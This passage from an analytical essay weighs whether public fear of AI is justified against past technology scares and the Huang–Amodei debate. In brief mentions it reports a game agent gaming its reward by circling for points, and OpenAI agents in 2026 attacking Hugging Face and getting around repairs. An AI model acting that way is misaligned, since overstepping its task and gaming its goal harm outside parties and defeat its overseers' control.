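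These dates show that Three Mile Island did not start the decline, though fear could have contributed earlier by adding to the cost of safety rules. Hansen and Tickner also point to the unsolved problem of radioactive waste, but they don't weigh any of this against the deaths from coal. Anyone deciding whether nuclear power is too dangerous needs that comparison, because a country that gives up a reactor usually still needs the electricity.

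### British beef

The public had more reason to worry about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, than officials admitted. BSE destroys the brains of cattle, and it spread because farmers fed cattle the ground-up remains of other cattle. British vets identified it in 1986. In 1989 a committee of scientists advised the government that the risk to people was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong.

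Ministers emphasized the first half of this advice. They took some precautions, such as banning cattle brains and certain other organs from food in 1989, but told the public that beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that 10 young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was BSE. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

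An official inquiry into BSE led by Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the British government had not lied about the risk to humans, because it had sincerely believed the risk was remote. But it was so anxious to prevent panic that it reassured people too much, and they felt betrayed when they learned the truth. This is the best real example supporting the claim that calming the public now reduces trust later, though it is only one case.

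The most frightened people were wrong too. Some scientists feared tens of thousands of deaths or more. The ban on brains and organs probably kept the toll down, so precaution as well as error accounts for the gap between 178 deaths and the worst forecasts. BSE is also hard to classify. The European Environment Agency's first report cited it as a warning that officials had neglected, but Hansen and colleagues examined a claim that it was a false alarm and decided that the question was still open.

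Two years after Dorrell's announcement, a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. British health officials told parents that the vaccine was safe, and this time they were right. Hansen and Tickner note that a series of large studies found no link, and that 10 of the original study's 12 authors withdrew their support for its findings in 2004. Vaccination rates fell anyway. Some parents may have remembered the earlier assurances about beef, though it is hard to prove how much BSE contributed. Parents could have learned more from the evidence than from the officials' confidence. The 1990 assurance about beef rested mostly on the absence of human cases of a disease that takes years to appear, but by 2002 research covering hundreds of thousands of children supported the assurance about MMR.

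### Genetically modified food

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by altering a plant's DNA directly, for example to help it resist insects. The first whole GM food sold in the United States, a slow-softening tomato, went on sale in 1994. From about 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops, largely because the public and several governments opposed them.

Genetically modified (GM) crops had been on sale for more than 20 years when the U.S. National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of their safety in 2016. The review covered about 900 studies and publications and found no convincing evidence that the GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. In Pew surveys from 2014, 88 percent of scientists belonging to a large American scientific society said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American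 adults.

Hansen and colleagues nevertheless classified GM organisms as "the jury is still out", which the Scientific Alliance thought looked more like activism than science. The classification is easier to defend for environmental effects than for food safety, since a crop that is safe to eat can still harm insects or spread resistance among weeds. The Nature Institute, which welcomed the agency's 2013 report, said it was still possible to act on genetic engineering before the "late lessons" arrive. The same can be said of any technology that has not yet done serious harm, so people who hold this view should say what evidence would settle the question.

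Many opponents of GM food also objected to the power of seed companies or the lack of labels. Like distrust of AI companies, these objections may be fair even if the product is safe. But fear about health did do harm. In 2002 Zambia's government refused American GM corn during a severe food shortage, partly because it was unsure the corn was safe to eat, although Americans had been eating it for years.

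### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits to save memory. Their programs would treat "00" as 1900, so a bank's computer might calculate in January 2000 that a loan due the previous month still had 99 years to run. Companies and governments worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion finding and fixing such faults. Some newspapers predicted power cuts and falling aircraft.

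Few computer systems failed on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the Y2K bug had never been a serious danger, but successful repairs would also have led to few failures. Suppose half of all programs would have failed, and programmers fixed 98 percent of those. Only 1 percent of all programs would then fail, and someone who looked only at the results would put the original danger at 1 percent instead of 50 percent.

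Some of the faults that programmers missed caused harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of the risk that their baby had Down's syndrome.

Skeptics can fairly point out that some countries, such as Italy and Russia, spent far less on Y2K repairs than the United States or Britain and also had few serious failures. This was partly because they depended less on computers and got repaired software from companies abroad, but the comparison still suggests that richer countries wasted some money. The fear was probably justified for payrolls and invoices but greatly exaggerated for aircraft.

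Programmers could check whether the basic fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward to 2000 and watching what happened. Developers can do something similar with AI agents by testing them on tasks where misbehavior would do no harm, but they can't observe in advance how a more capable system will behave. Tests meant to be harmless can also reach real companies, as happened in 2026.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

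In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. One planned experiment would have put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria could escape and give people cancer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, who had planned the experiment, publicly asked biologists everywhere to stop certain kinds of work until they understood the danger better.

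About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with safeguards that matched the estimated risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous ones would have to wait. The U.S. National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence grew that the bacteria were much less dangerous than people had feared. By 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by bacteria.

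The original worry might well count as a false alarm by the definition used for the 88 cases, but it disrupted little research. The pause lasted months and covered only some experiments, and scientists loosened the rules when they learned more. The people who raised the alarm knew the technique better than anyone and were asking for limits on their own work.

Critics of Asilomar pointed out that the scientists mostly discussed accidents, set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and made decisions for a public that was barely represented. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied the question. The panel let the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

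The pause was easier to arrange than a pause in AI would be. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money that came with conditions, and hardly any companies had invested in it. Biologists who waited might lose credit for a discovery, but their employers wouldn't lose billions of dollars in sales.

### Panics over new media

The best evidence for the view that the fear of AI will pass comes from the history of books, radio and screens. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a series of closely similar fears. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context*, people in the 18th century worried about "reading addiction", and some thought novels would lead the young to copy the risky behavior in them. In 1941 an American pediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted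 to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Parents later had similar fears about television, video games and smartphones.

Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, named the cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a rock uphill forever. A new technology becomes popular with the young, and adults worry. Politicians turn to scientists for answers, often offering funding. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they begin again with basic questions, such as whether more hours of use go with more unhappiness. Before they have good answers, a newer technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

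This pattern is much more regular than anything in the list of 88. It suggests that adults will worry about almost any new medium that children like, whether or not it is harmful, so their worry is very weak evidence of harm.

But a panic can fade without being refuted. On Orben's account, people move on to a new worry before research settles the old one, so the fact that nobody now fears the radio is weak evidence that it did children no harm. She criticizes the research as slow and wasteful, but she doesn't claim that every new medium is safe. A medium designed to hold a user's attention could do more harm than a novel.

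*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the idea of a panic to AI and lists signs of panicky writing, including religious language about the end times, references to films such as *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping controls with no mention of their drawbacks. It also acknowledges that calling a reaction a "technopanic" doesn't mean the technology is harmless.

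The last sign on their list is useful, because a proposal that ignores its own drawbacks is a bad one even if the danger is real. The other signs describe how people write about AI rather than what AI does. Mazur found that hyped warnings were as likely to be valid as any others, so a hyped article on extinction is no reason to think extinction less likely.

Media panics are also mostly about the harm people might do to themselves or their children by choosing to use something. They are therefore a fair comparison for worries about chatbots and teenagers, but a poor one for worries about an AI agent breaking into the computers of a company that never used it.

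### What carries over to AI

The available lists of past public fears can't be used to estimate how likely the fear of AI is to be right. Hansen and colleagues found 4 false alarms among 88 cases and Mazur found 13 among 31, mostly because they started from different lists and used different definitions. People who class AI with industrial chemicals will expect the fear to be right fairly often, while those who class it with radio and television will expect it to be wrong, and there is no neutral way to choose between these comparisons.

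Applying Bayes' rule also requires counting the technologies people accepted calmly, which lists of past alarms leave out. From the 1930s, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, and later in spray cans, with hardly any public concern. The chemicals were not poisonous and did not burn, so they seemed safer than what they replaced. In 1974, two chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer.

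History is even less help in judging the risk of human extinction. A record of past technologies cannot include one that wiped out humanity, because nobody would have survived to write it. The record would therefore look equally reassuring whether the risk had always been tiny or people had been lucky so far.

The individual cases are more useful than an average because each shows how a particular mistake happens. The British government treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Germany closed one source of danger without counting the deaths from what replaced it. With AI, a company could make the first mistake by announcing that its agents are safe because no customer has complained, and a government could make the second by banning a medical AI without counting the patients it would have helped.

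None of these technologies could choose its own actions in pursuit of a goal. The altered bacteria come closest, since they could have multiplied outside the laboratory without help, but they could not have searched for a way out. Programs repaired in 1999 also stayed repaired, whereas agents at OpenAI got around the repairs within days.

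## What AI researchers and companies have told the public

People who work on computers have argued about losing control of them since the first programs that could learn. In May 1960 the journal Science published a warning by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In September it published a reply by Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist.

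### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) entirely rejected the belief, held by many people at the time, that machines were safe because they could produce only what someone had put into them. His evidence was an IBM checkers program that Samuel had written. The program used its past games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat Samuel.

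Wiener conceded that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but he feared that they would do so too late, because machines work so much faster than people. An off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know it is time to press it, just as perfect brakes won't save a driver who notices a wall too late.

Wiener also worried about the goals people would give machines. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after a machine kills his son. Wiener thought that automatic machines would carry out instructions just as literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

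The same mistake would be far worse in a machine that decided when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might take actions that would win the game but destroy the country.

Samuel replied that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", according to an extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer wrote. He accepted that machines would one day rewrite their own rules and design more powerful machines, but only after a person had shown them how. He thought this person would need to understand more than the machine did.

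Samuel and Wiener were mostly answering different questions. Samuel denied that a machine could want something of its own, but Wiener's argument requires only that a machine pursue a badly chosen goal. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner without having a will. Making the millionth bottle is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because it follows from what the owner asked for.

Samuel's point about instruction was a better reason for confidence, because programmers in 1960 wrote every rule, including the rules for learning. Developers today train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, and they don't write the rules it ends up following. Nobody showed OpenAI's agents how to attack Hugging Face. Samuel could still say that everything in the model came from people, since they chose the training method, but that no longer implies they understand more than the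 model does.

Samuel kept his opinion for at least 20 years. Commenting on another of Wiener's papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised it as "level-headed", unlike some later ones such as the Science article. He feared that, had Wiener, who died in 1964, still been alive, recent progress would have made his "obsession with the dangers of automation" even worse.

### IBM and the "quick moron"

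The evidence supports only part of the often-told story that IBM gave up AI research in this period because it frightened the public.

In the 1950s, Collier's magazine asked its readers, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" IBM tried to reassure the public, an effort that *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) traces to the early 1950s. In 1957 the company helped to sponsor *Desk Set*, a romantic comedy in which Katharine Hepburn plays a librarian who suspects that a computer will take her job. IBM lent the equipment and trained people to operate it. In the film, the computer malfunctions when a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and it is fixed with a bobby pin. The librarians keep their jobs. A second computer goes to the payroll department, but the film doesn't show what happens to the clerks there.

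IBM had a commercial reason to reassure people, and it was largely right about jobs at the time. Ensmenger writes that computers rarely displaced workers on a large scale in the 1950s and early 1960s, outside a few occupations. Most of the resistance came from managers, whose work the new systems often changed.

The claim about AI research comes mainly from Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979), which NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI* quotes at length. McCorduck writes that IBM's sales executives worried that programs able to play chess or prove theorems would make customers too uneasy to buy computers. They responded with a campaign describing the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron", able to do only what people told it. McCorduck also gives a reason unrelated to fear: stockholders had demanded that the company's president, Thomas Watson Jr., explain why IBM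 was wasting money on games.

IBM then seems to have cut back its AI research without ending it, so NCCU's claim that the company suspended its AI projects is too simple. According to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a history published by the U.S. National Academies, an internal IBM report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, but work on checkers and chess continued. The chapter's account of this decision does not mention public fear, and IBM seems to have worried more about customers and stockholders than about the general public. Samuel was still a consultant to IBM's director of research in 1964, and the company later put money into speech recognition.

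The sales slogan closely resembled Samuel's argument in Science. The argument is weak because a machine can do harm without a will, and it would be just as weak if Samuel had worked for a university. A suspicious reader could instead have dismissed it because Samuel's employer profited from it.

### The mood in 1964

American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to historian Sungook Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004). Supporters hoped that automation would free workers from drudgery, while critics thought it would put them out of work or turn them into parts of the machinery. Many people found thinking machines in particular more threatening than promising.

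*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long feature in Fortune, discussed three fears: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that people felt inferior, and that people would let them make important decisions because their answers looked so neat. Burck thought the first fear was wrong because computers would help the economy grow.

To answer the fear of superior machines, Burck turned to Samuel, who admitted that somebody might eventually build a machine that was as complex as the brain and acted independently. Samuel thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that copying all the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection.

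That estimate is far too high by the article's own figures. Burck gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each. The cells would cost $500 million and the trillion connections $10 billion, for a total of $10.5 billion. The estimate he printed is nearly 100 million times larger, which would have been very reassuring to readers worried about machines.

The fear of handing over decisions came from an article in Science by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler. They warned that people would let computers settle questions too subtle to define precisely, and that military computers might react before the people nominally in charge had time to judge. Burck called this case "one-sided" because it rested on "supposition and extrapolation" rather than experience, but he thought only fools would ignore it.

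He gave two reasons for staying calm: the warnings themselves showed that people were unlikely to overlook the danger, and a company that gave up its judgement to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. The first is really a reason to keep issuing warnings. The second is doubtful, because competition can also reward a company that saves money by checking its machines less.

Burck's feature also includes some confident predictions of progress. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within 10 years, and in 1964 he still believed it. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

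### Calm from the profession, 2009 to 2016

By 2008 some writers expected an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would design better machines ever faster. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, set up a panel to consider such ideas. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a site chosen to recall the biologists' meeting there in 1975.

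Most of the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control was likely. It recommended more research on how to predict and verify what complex systems would do, and suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely the extreme outcomes were. Unlike the biologists, the panel did not ask anyone to stop an experiment, which was reasonable when no AI system could do much.

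In 2016, a group of 17 experts wrote the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that Horvitz had started. They found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity. They also warned that a society that approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion" would make mistakes that slowed the technology or drove it underground, which would hinder work on making AI safe.

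Huang makes almost the same argument today. The argument is a prediction about the effects of fear, not a claim about whether AI is dangerous, and a panel of computer scientists had no special knowledge of how societies react to fear. The panel's finding about danger was also limited to the near future. The panelists wrote that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own or was likely to soon. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't clearly prove the panel wrong, because those agents were pursuing tasks that people had set.

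The same year, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, published a more combative report, *"It's Going to Kill Us!" And Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that such myths could lead governments to hold back a technology that would raise living standards. That January, ITIF had given its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for opponents of innovation, to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse.

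Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked the AAAI's fellows, an honorary group of senior researchers, when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent thought it would take more than 25 years, and 25 percent thought it would never happen. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

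Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine that the survey didn't support the headline. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A researcher who expected it in 30 years and thought it might kill everyone would have been counted among the 67.5 percent. An engineer who learns that a dam will probably fail in 30 years can likewise worry about it now, especially if the repair will take 20.

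Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey. Etzioni made a better point when he wrote that predictions of doom tend to leave out the medical errors and car accidents that AI might prevent. Those benefits matter regardless of what the survey's respondents believed about superintelligence.

### Warnings from the companies

Some people who later led AI companies were already worried. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of leading AI companies were now giving the public reasons to fear AI, after the profession's official panels had asked people to fear it less.

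Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a former technology journalist, discussed how much fear of AI is appropriate in a speech at a conference in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark says that humanity finds real creatures, and that some people are spending a lot of money to persuade everyone that they are clothes. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

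He gives three main reasons for being afraid. One is that Anthropic's newest model at the time, Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of what researchers call situational awareness, sometimes acting as though it knew it was an AI. Another is that AI had begun to write useful parts of the programs that developers use to build the next AI. The third is an experiment that he and Amodei described at OpenAI in December 2016. They had trained a program to race a boat in a video game by rewarding it for points. The boat never finished the race. It kept circling to run over the same high-scoring target, hitting walls and catching fire as it went.

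The boat is a real example of the problem Wiener described with his bottle factory. It was good at pursuing its goal, but that goal differed slightly from what its designers wanted. Clark says there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained to be helpful. The fault does arise in the same way in both, but unlike the boat, a language model with tools can do harm outside a game.

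Clark's talk of creatures is more doubtful. He says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is truly self-aware, because the behavior shows that something complex is happening inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict. But a reader who pictures a creature in a dark room will probably imagine something that wants to hurt them. The boat wanted only points, if it wanted anything, and nothing in the three reasons shows that AI wants to hurt people.

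His proposals are milder than his imagery. He wants AI researchers to spend less time persuading people of particular dangers and more time listening to their worries. He tells the public to force companies like his own to publish data on jobs, monitor how their products affect children and mental health, and reveal what they know about models that misbehave. He also expects a crisis, which he says would give politicians "air cover for more ambitious things".

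David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded on X the day after Clark published the speech. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's.

The remark about air cover gives Sacks some support, since it shows that Clark had thought about how alarm could help pass laws. But people who sincerely believe in a danger also plan for when others will listen. Sacks's accusation also doesn't weaken Clark's evidence, because whether the boat went in circles doesn't depend on what Anthropic hoped to gain by mentioning it.

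### Second thoughts about jobs

In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20 percent. Huang replied that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said.

By May 2026 the warnings had softened. Altman told a conference in Sydney that there would be no "jobs apocalypse", according to an AFP report in Japan Today. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and admitted his "intuitions were just off". Amodei now suggested that even if AI took over 90 percent of the work, people doing the remaining 10 percent would be vastly more productive.

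The same report quotes Huang, who called it "just too lazy" for chief executives to blame layoffs on AI. He said AI had become useful only six months earlier, so it could not have caused layoffs two years ago, and he thought executives had mentioned it to sound smart. This is a good argument about old layoffs but a much weaker one about new layoffs. The bank Standard Chartered had just announced that it would cut thousands of jobs by 2030 as AI took over administrative work, and by Huang's own account AI was now good enough to do some of that work.

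Most economic institutions, including the European Central Bank, still found only small effects on employment. These findings cast doubt on the most alarming forecast, but it is too early to call it a failure because its five-year period runs until 2030. Lisa Cook, a governor of the U.S. Federal Reserve, warned in the same week that the full effects might still be to come and that losses could arrive before any gains.

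The report also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public soon and needed investors' support. Altman may have changed his mind because the jobs had not disappeared, because frightening people could now put off investors, or for both reasons. Readers can't tell which from his statement alone, but they can check whether he is right against employment figures.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

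Amodei did not soften his warnings about losing control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed independent safety evaluators inside the leading companies, common safety standards and international cooperation, according to Hong's summary in Fortune.

Each proposal addresses a problem that a company can't solve alone. Independent evaluators matter because, so far, the public has learned about most incidents from the companies that caused them. Common standards would keep a careful company from losing business to a careless one, and international cooperation would do the same for countries.

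Wiener had made a related argument in 1960, writing that science can't justify the "naive assumption" that using new powers as fast as possible is always best. He thought an individual scientist sees too little of the whole process to know where it leads, and so must keep asking. Unlike Wiener, Amodei runs an AI company, which would have to slow down with the rest.

Critics ask why Dario Amodei keeps building something he thinks could be catastrophic. Anthropic usually answers that others will build it anyway, so it is better to have careful developers among the leaders. Every company in a race can say this, and if they all do, the race continues. The answer is therefore a weak defense of Anthropic but a fairly good reason for an agreement that binds everyone. Even if Amodei were a hypocrite, his warning could be correct.

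### Huang's case, claim by claim

Huang's position hardened during 2026. In January, on the podcast No Priors, he said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the hopeful or the fearful view of AI entirely, according to TechSpot. In July he said the warnings had served their purpose. By September he was saying there was a zero percent chance that the world would end by 2030.

In January he said that when 90 percent of the messages about AI are pessimistic, people are scared away from investments that would make it safer and more useful. The 90 percent looks like a figure of speech. Investment in AI has grown enormously while the warnings have been in the news. Clark said in October 2025 that the leading developers had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure for training AI and would spend hundreds of billions the next. Much of that money goes to Nvidia. The warnings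 evidently did not stop investment, though it might have grown faster without them.

Huang could still be right about safety spending, which is a small part of the total. Fear might deter some investors, but it is also the main reason anyone pays for safety research, since a company that saw no danger in AI would have little reason to hire people to look for it.

His complaint that forecasts of doom are unscientific is partly right. Scribner quotes him as saying of Hinton's estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton would probably agree, since he has called such estimates wild guesses. But Burck said much the same about Johnson and Kobler in 1964. A warning about something that has never happened has to rest on extrapolation, because a warning based on experience can come only after the first accident.

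Zero is also a strange number to choose. Under Bayes' rule, a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times anything is zero. Someone who meant it literally could not raise that probability even after a hundred incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Huang presumably means only that the chance is too small to worry about, which is an estimate, like Hinton's.

Huang also said the track record of AI doomers is "literally horrible". He can point to some badly wrong predictions. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still employ radiologists. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Hinton's forecast also supports Huang's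 worry about education, since a student who believed it might have chosen a different career.

These failed predictions concern dates, jobs and particular products. Warnings about how AI systems go wrong have been more accurate. Wiener described machines that pursue a badly specified goal faster than people can follow, and Clark and Amodei published a small example in 2016. In 2026, OpenAI's agents went far outside their task while trying to complete impossible exercises. People who expected this kind of behavior were right, even if they turn out to be wrong about extinction. Some reassuring predictions have also been wrong, such as Samuel's confident prediction that the people who instruct a machine will always understand more than it does.

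Huang thinks existing law is enough to hold AI companies responsible, and President Trump has taken the same position. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a weaker one when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. If a company worth $100 billion caused $400 billion in damage, its owners would lose at most $100 billion, and the victims would bear the other $300 billion. Liability also applies only after the harm has happened, and only if there is still someone to sue.

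In September Huang added that the companies asking for rules are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Whether that is true depends on what each proposal asks for. A proposal that protected companies from lawsuits in return for passing a safety test would prove his point. Independent evaluators and safety standards do not by themselves exempt companies from any law. An agreement among competitors to slow down might well need an exemption from competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Huang would be right to call that relief from a law, although it might be a good idea anyway.

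Huang said in the same interview, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Amodei could agree with this, because Huang didn't specify how fast AI companies should go, which is what the two disagree about.

### What a motive can show

Each side attributes the other's statements to self-interest, and all of the alleged motives are plausible. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that burden its rivals. Huang said in January that chief executives who ask for regulation are "deeply conflicted" and "advocating for themselves", and he has suggested that some of the talk of doom is meant to create business for the cybersecurity industry. His critics answer that he has a financial interest too, because he sells AI chips.

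A company's warning that its product might take over the world can also advertise the product, because it suggests that the product is powerful. The warning can also encourage rules that help the company. Suppose a law required every AI developer to pay $5 million a year for safety audits. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large company might gain an advantage over the start-up even if the audits did nothing to improve safety.

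Whether a safety law hurts start-ups depends on how it is written. Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025 by pointing to a California safety law that Anthropic had supported, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A rule like that burdens Anthropic and its large competitors but not start-ups, so it is poor evidence of a plot against start-ups. Other rules that Anthropic supports could still hurt smaller companies, so each has to be checked separately.

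Reassurance can also protect sales, as it did at IBM. Nvidia would lose money if its customers slowed down. It also has an older commercial dispute with Anthropic, which wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. When Anthropic mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in a fake pregnant belly and among live lobsters, Nvidia denied that its chips had ever travelled that way, although TechSpot notes that Chinese customs had documented such cases. Both companies had money at stake, but the customs records were better evidence of whether the smuggling had happened than either company's financial interest.

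The AFP report suggested that the coming share sales gave Altman and Amodei a reason to play down job losses in May. Karpf cited Anthropic's share sale in September as a reason to be suspicious of Amodei's warnings. If a plan to sell shares can explain both reassuring and alarming statements, it doesn't help anyone judge either.

Bayes' rule shows how much a speaker's motive should matter. Suppose that an honest speaker warns the public 80 percent of the time when a technology is dangerous and 20 percent when it is harmless, and otherwise reassures them. A self-interested speaker always says whatever benefits them, true or not. In the table, the starting probability that the technology is dangerous is 10 percent. The middle column is for a speaker who may have a motive to warn, and the last column is for one who may have a motive to reassure.

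| Chance that self-interest alone decides what the speaker says | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 percent | 3 percent |
| 50 percent | 14 percent | 7 percent |
| Certain | 10 percent | 10 percent |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a speaker's motive can only move the estimate back toward where it started, never past it. At worst, the statement is worthless as evidence. So it is a mistake to conclude that AI is safe because Amodei profits from warnings, or that it is dangerous because Huang profits when the public is calm. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to give it when there was no danger.

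The timing of a statement can help show how much a motive influenced it. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity in 2015, before he had an AI company, so he can't have said it to sell ChatGPT. In 1981, long after leaving IBM for Stanford, Samuel still thought Wiener's fears were excessive, so he probably hadn't argued against Wiener just to please his employer. This is good evidence that both men were sincere, but weaker evidence that they were right.

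Employees are sometimes more believable than their bosses because they have less control over what the company gains. AI company staff have issued their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. But staff often own shares, and those who work on safety may want their work to seem important. A better reason to listen to staff than their motives is that they may have seen test results that outsiders have not.

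A speaker's motives matter most when outsiders can't check the claim. Readers can compare Huang's statement about investment with company accounts, and can read a proposed law to see whom it exempts. But they can't check what a company's unreleased model did in training, so they have to decide how far to trust the company. The data Clark wants the public to demand would make that trust less necessary if someone outside the company could verify it.

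## What public fear has changed so far

Huang says fear discourages investment in AI, while people who defend the fear say it makes companies and governments more careful. About half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, so either effect has had time to appear.

### Use and investment

Growing public fear of AI did not stop people from adopting it. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2025 and 800 million that October, though these are worldwide figures and don't show what worried Americans did.

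Businesses adopted AI too. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent, so disappointing results may have held some firms back more than fear did. Adoption by firms is also a poor measure of what their workers want, since employees may use their company's AI assistant every day and still dislike it.

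Spending grew much faster. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to the Financial Times. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* put their combined 2026 plans for AI infrastructure at $650 billion. After the companies reported first-quarter results, the Financial Times put their total capital spending plans for the year at about $725 billion, 77 percent more than in 2025.

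Fear has not stopped investment, but nobody can observe how much more companies would have spent without it, because their accounts don't show forgone spending. If fear had cut spending by 10 percent, to $750 billion, companies would have spent about $833 billion without it.

The real loss may be smaller. In *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*, Goldman (2026) reported for CNN that builders are short of construction materials, chips and electrical equipment. When buyers are already waiting in line for chips, losing a few nervous ones shortens the line without reducing the number of chips sold.

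### Opposition to data centers

Public resistance has had a more visible effect on data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Data Center Watch, a research group, tracks projects that local opposition has helped to stop or slow. Its *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covered about two years, up to early 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion the next quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

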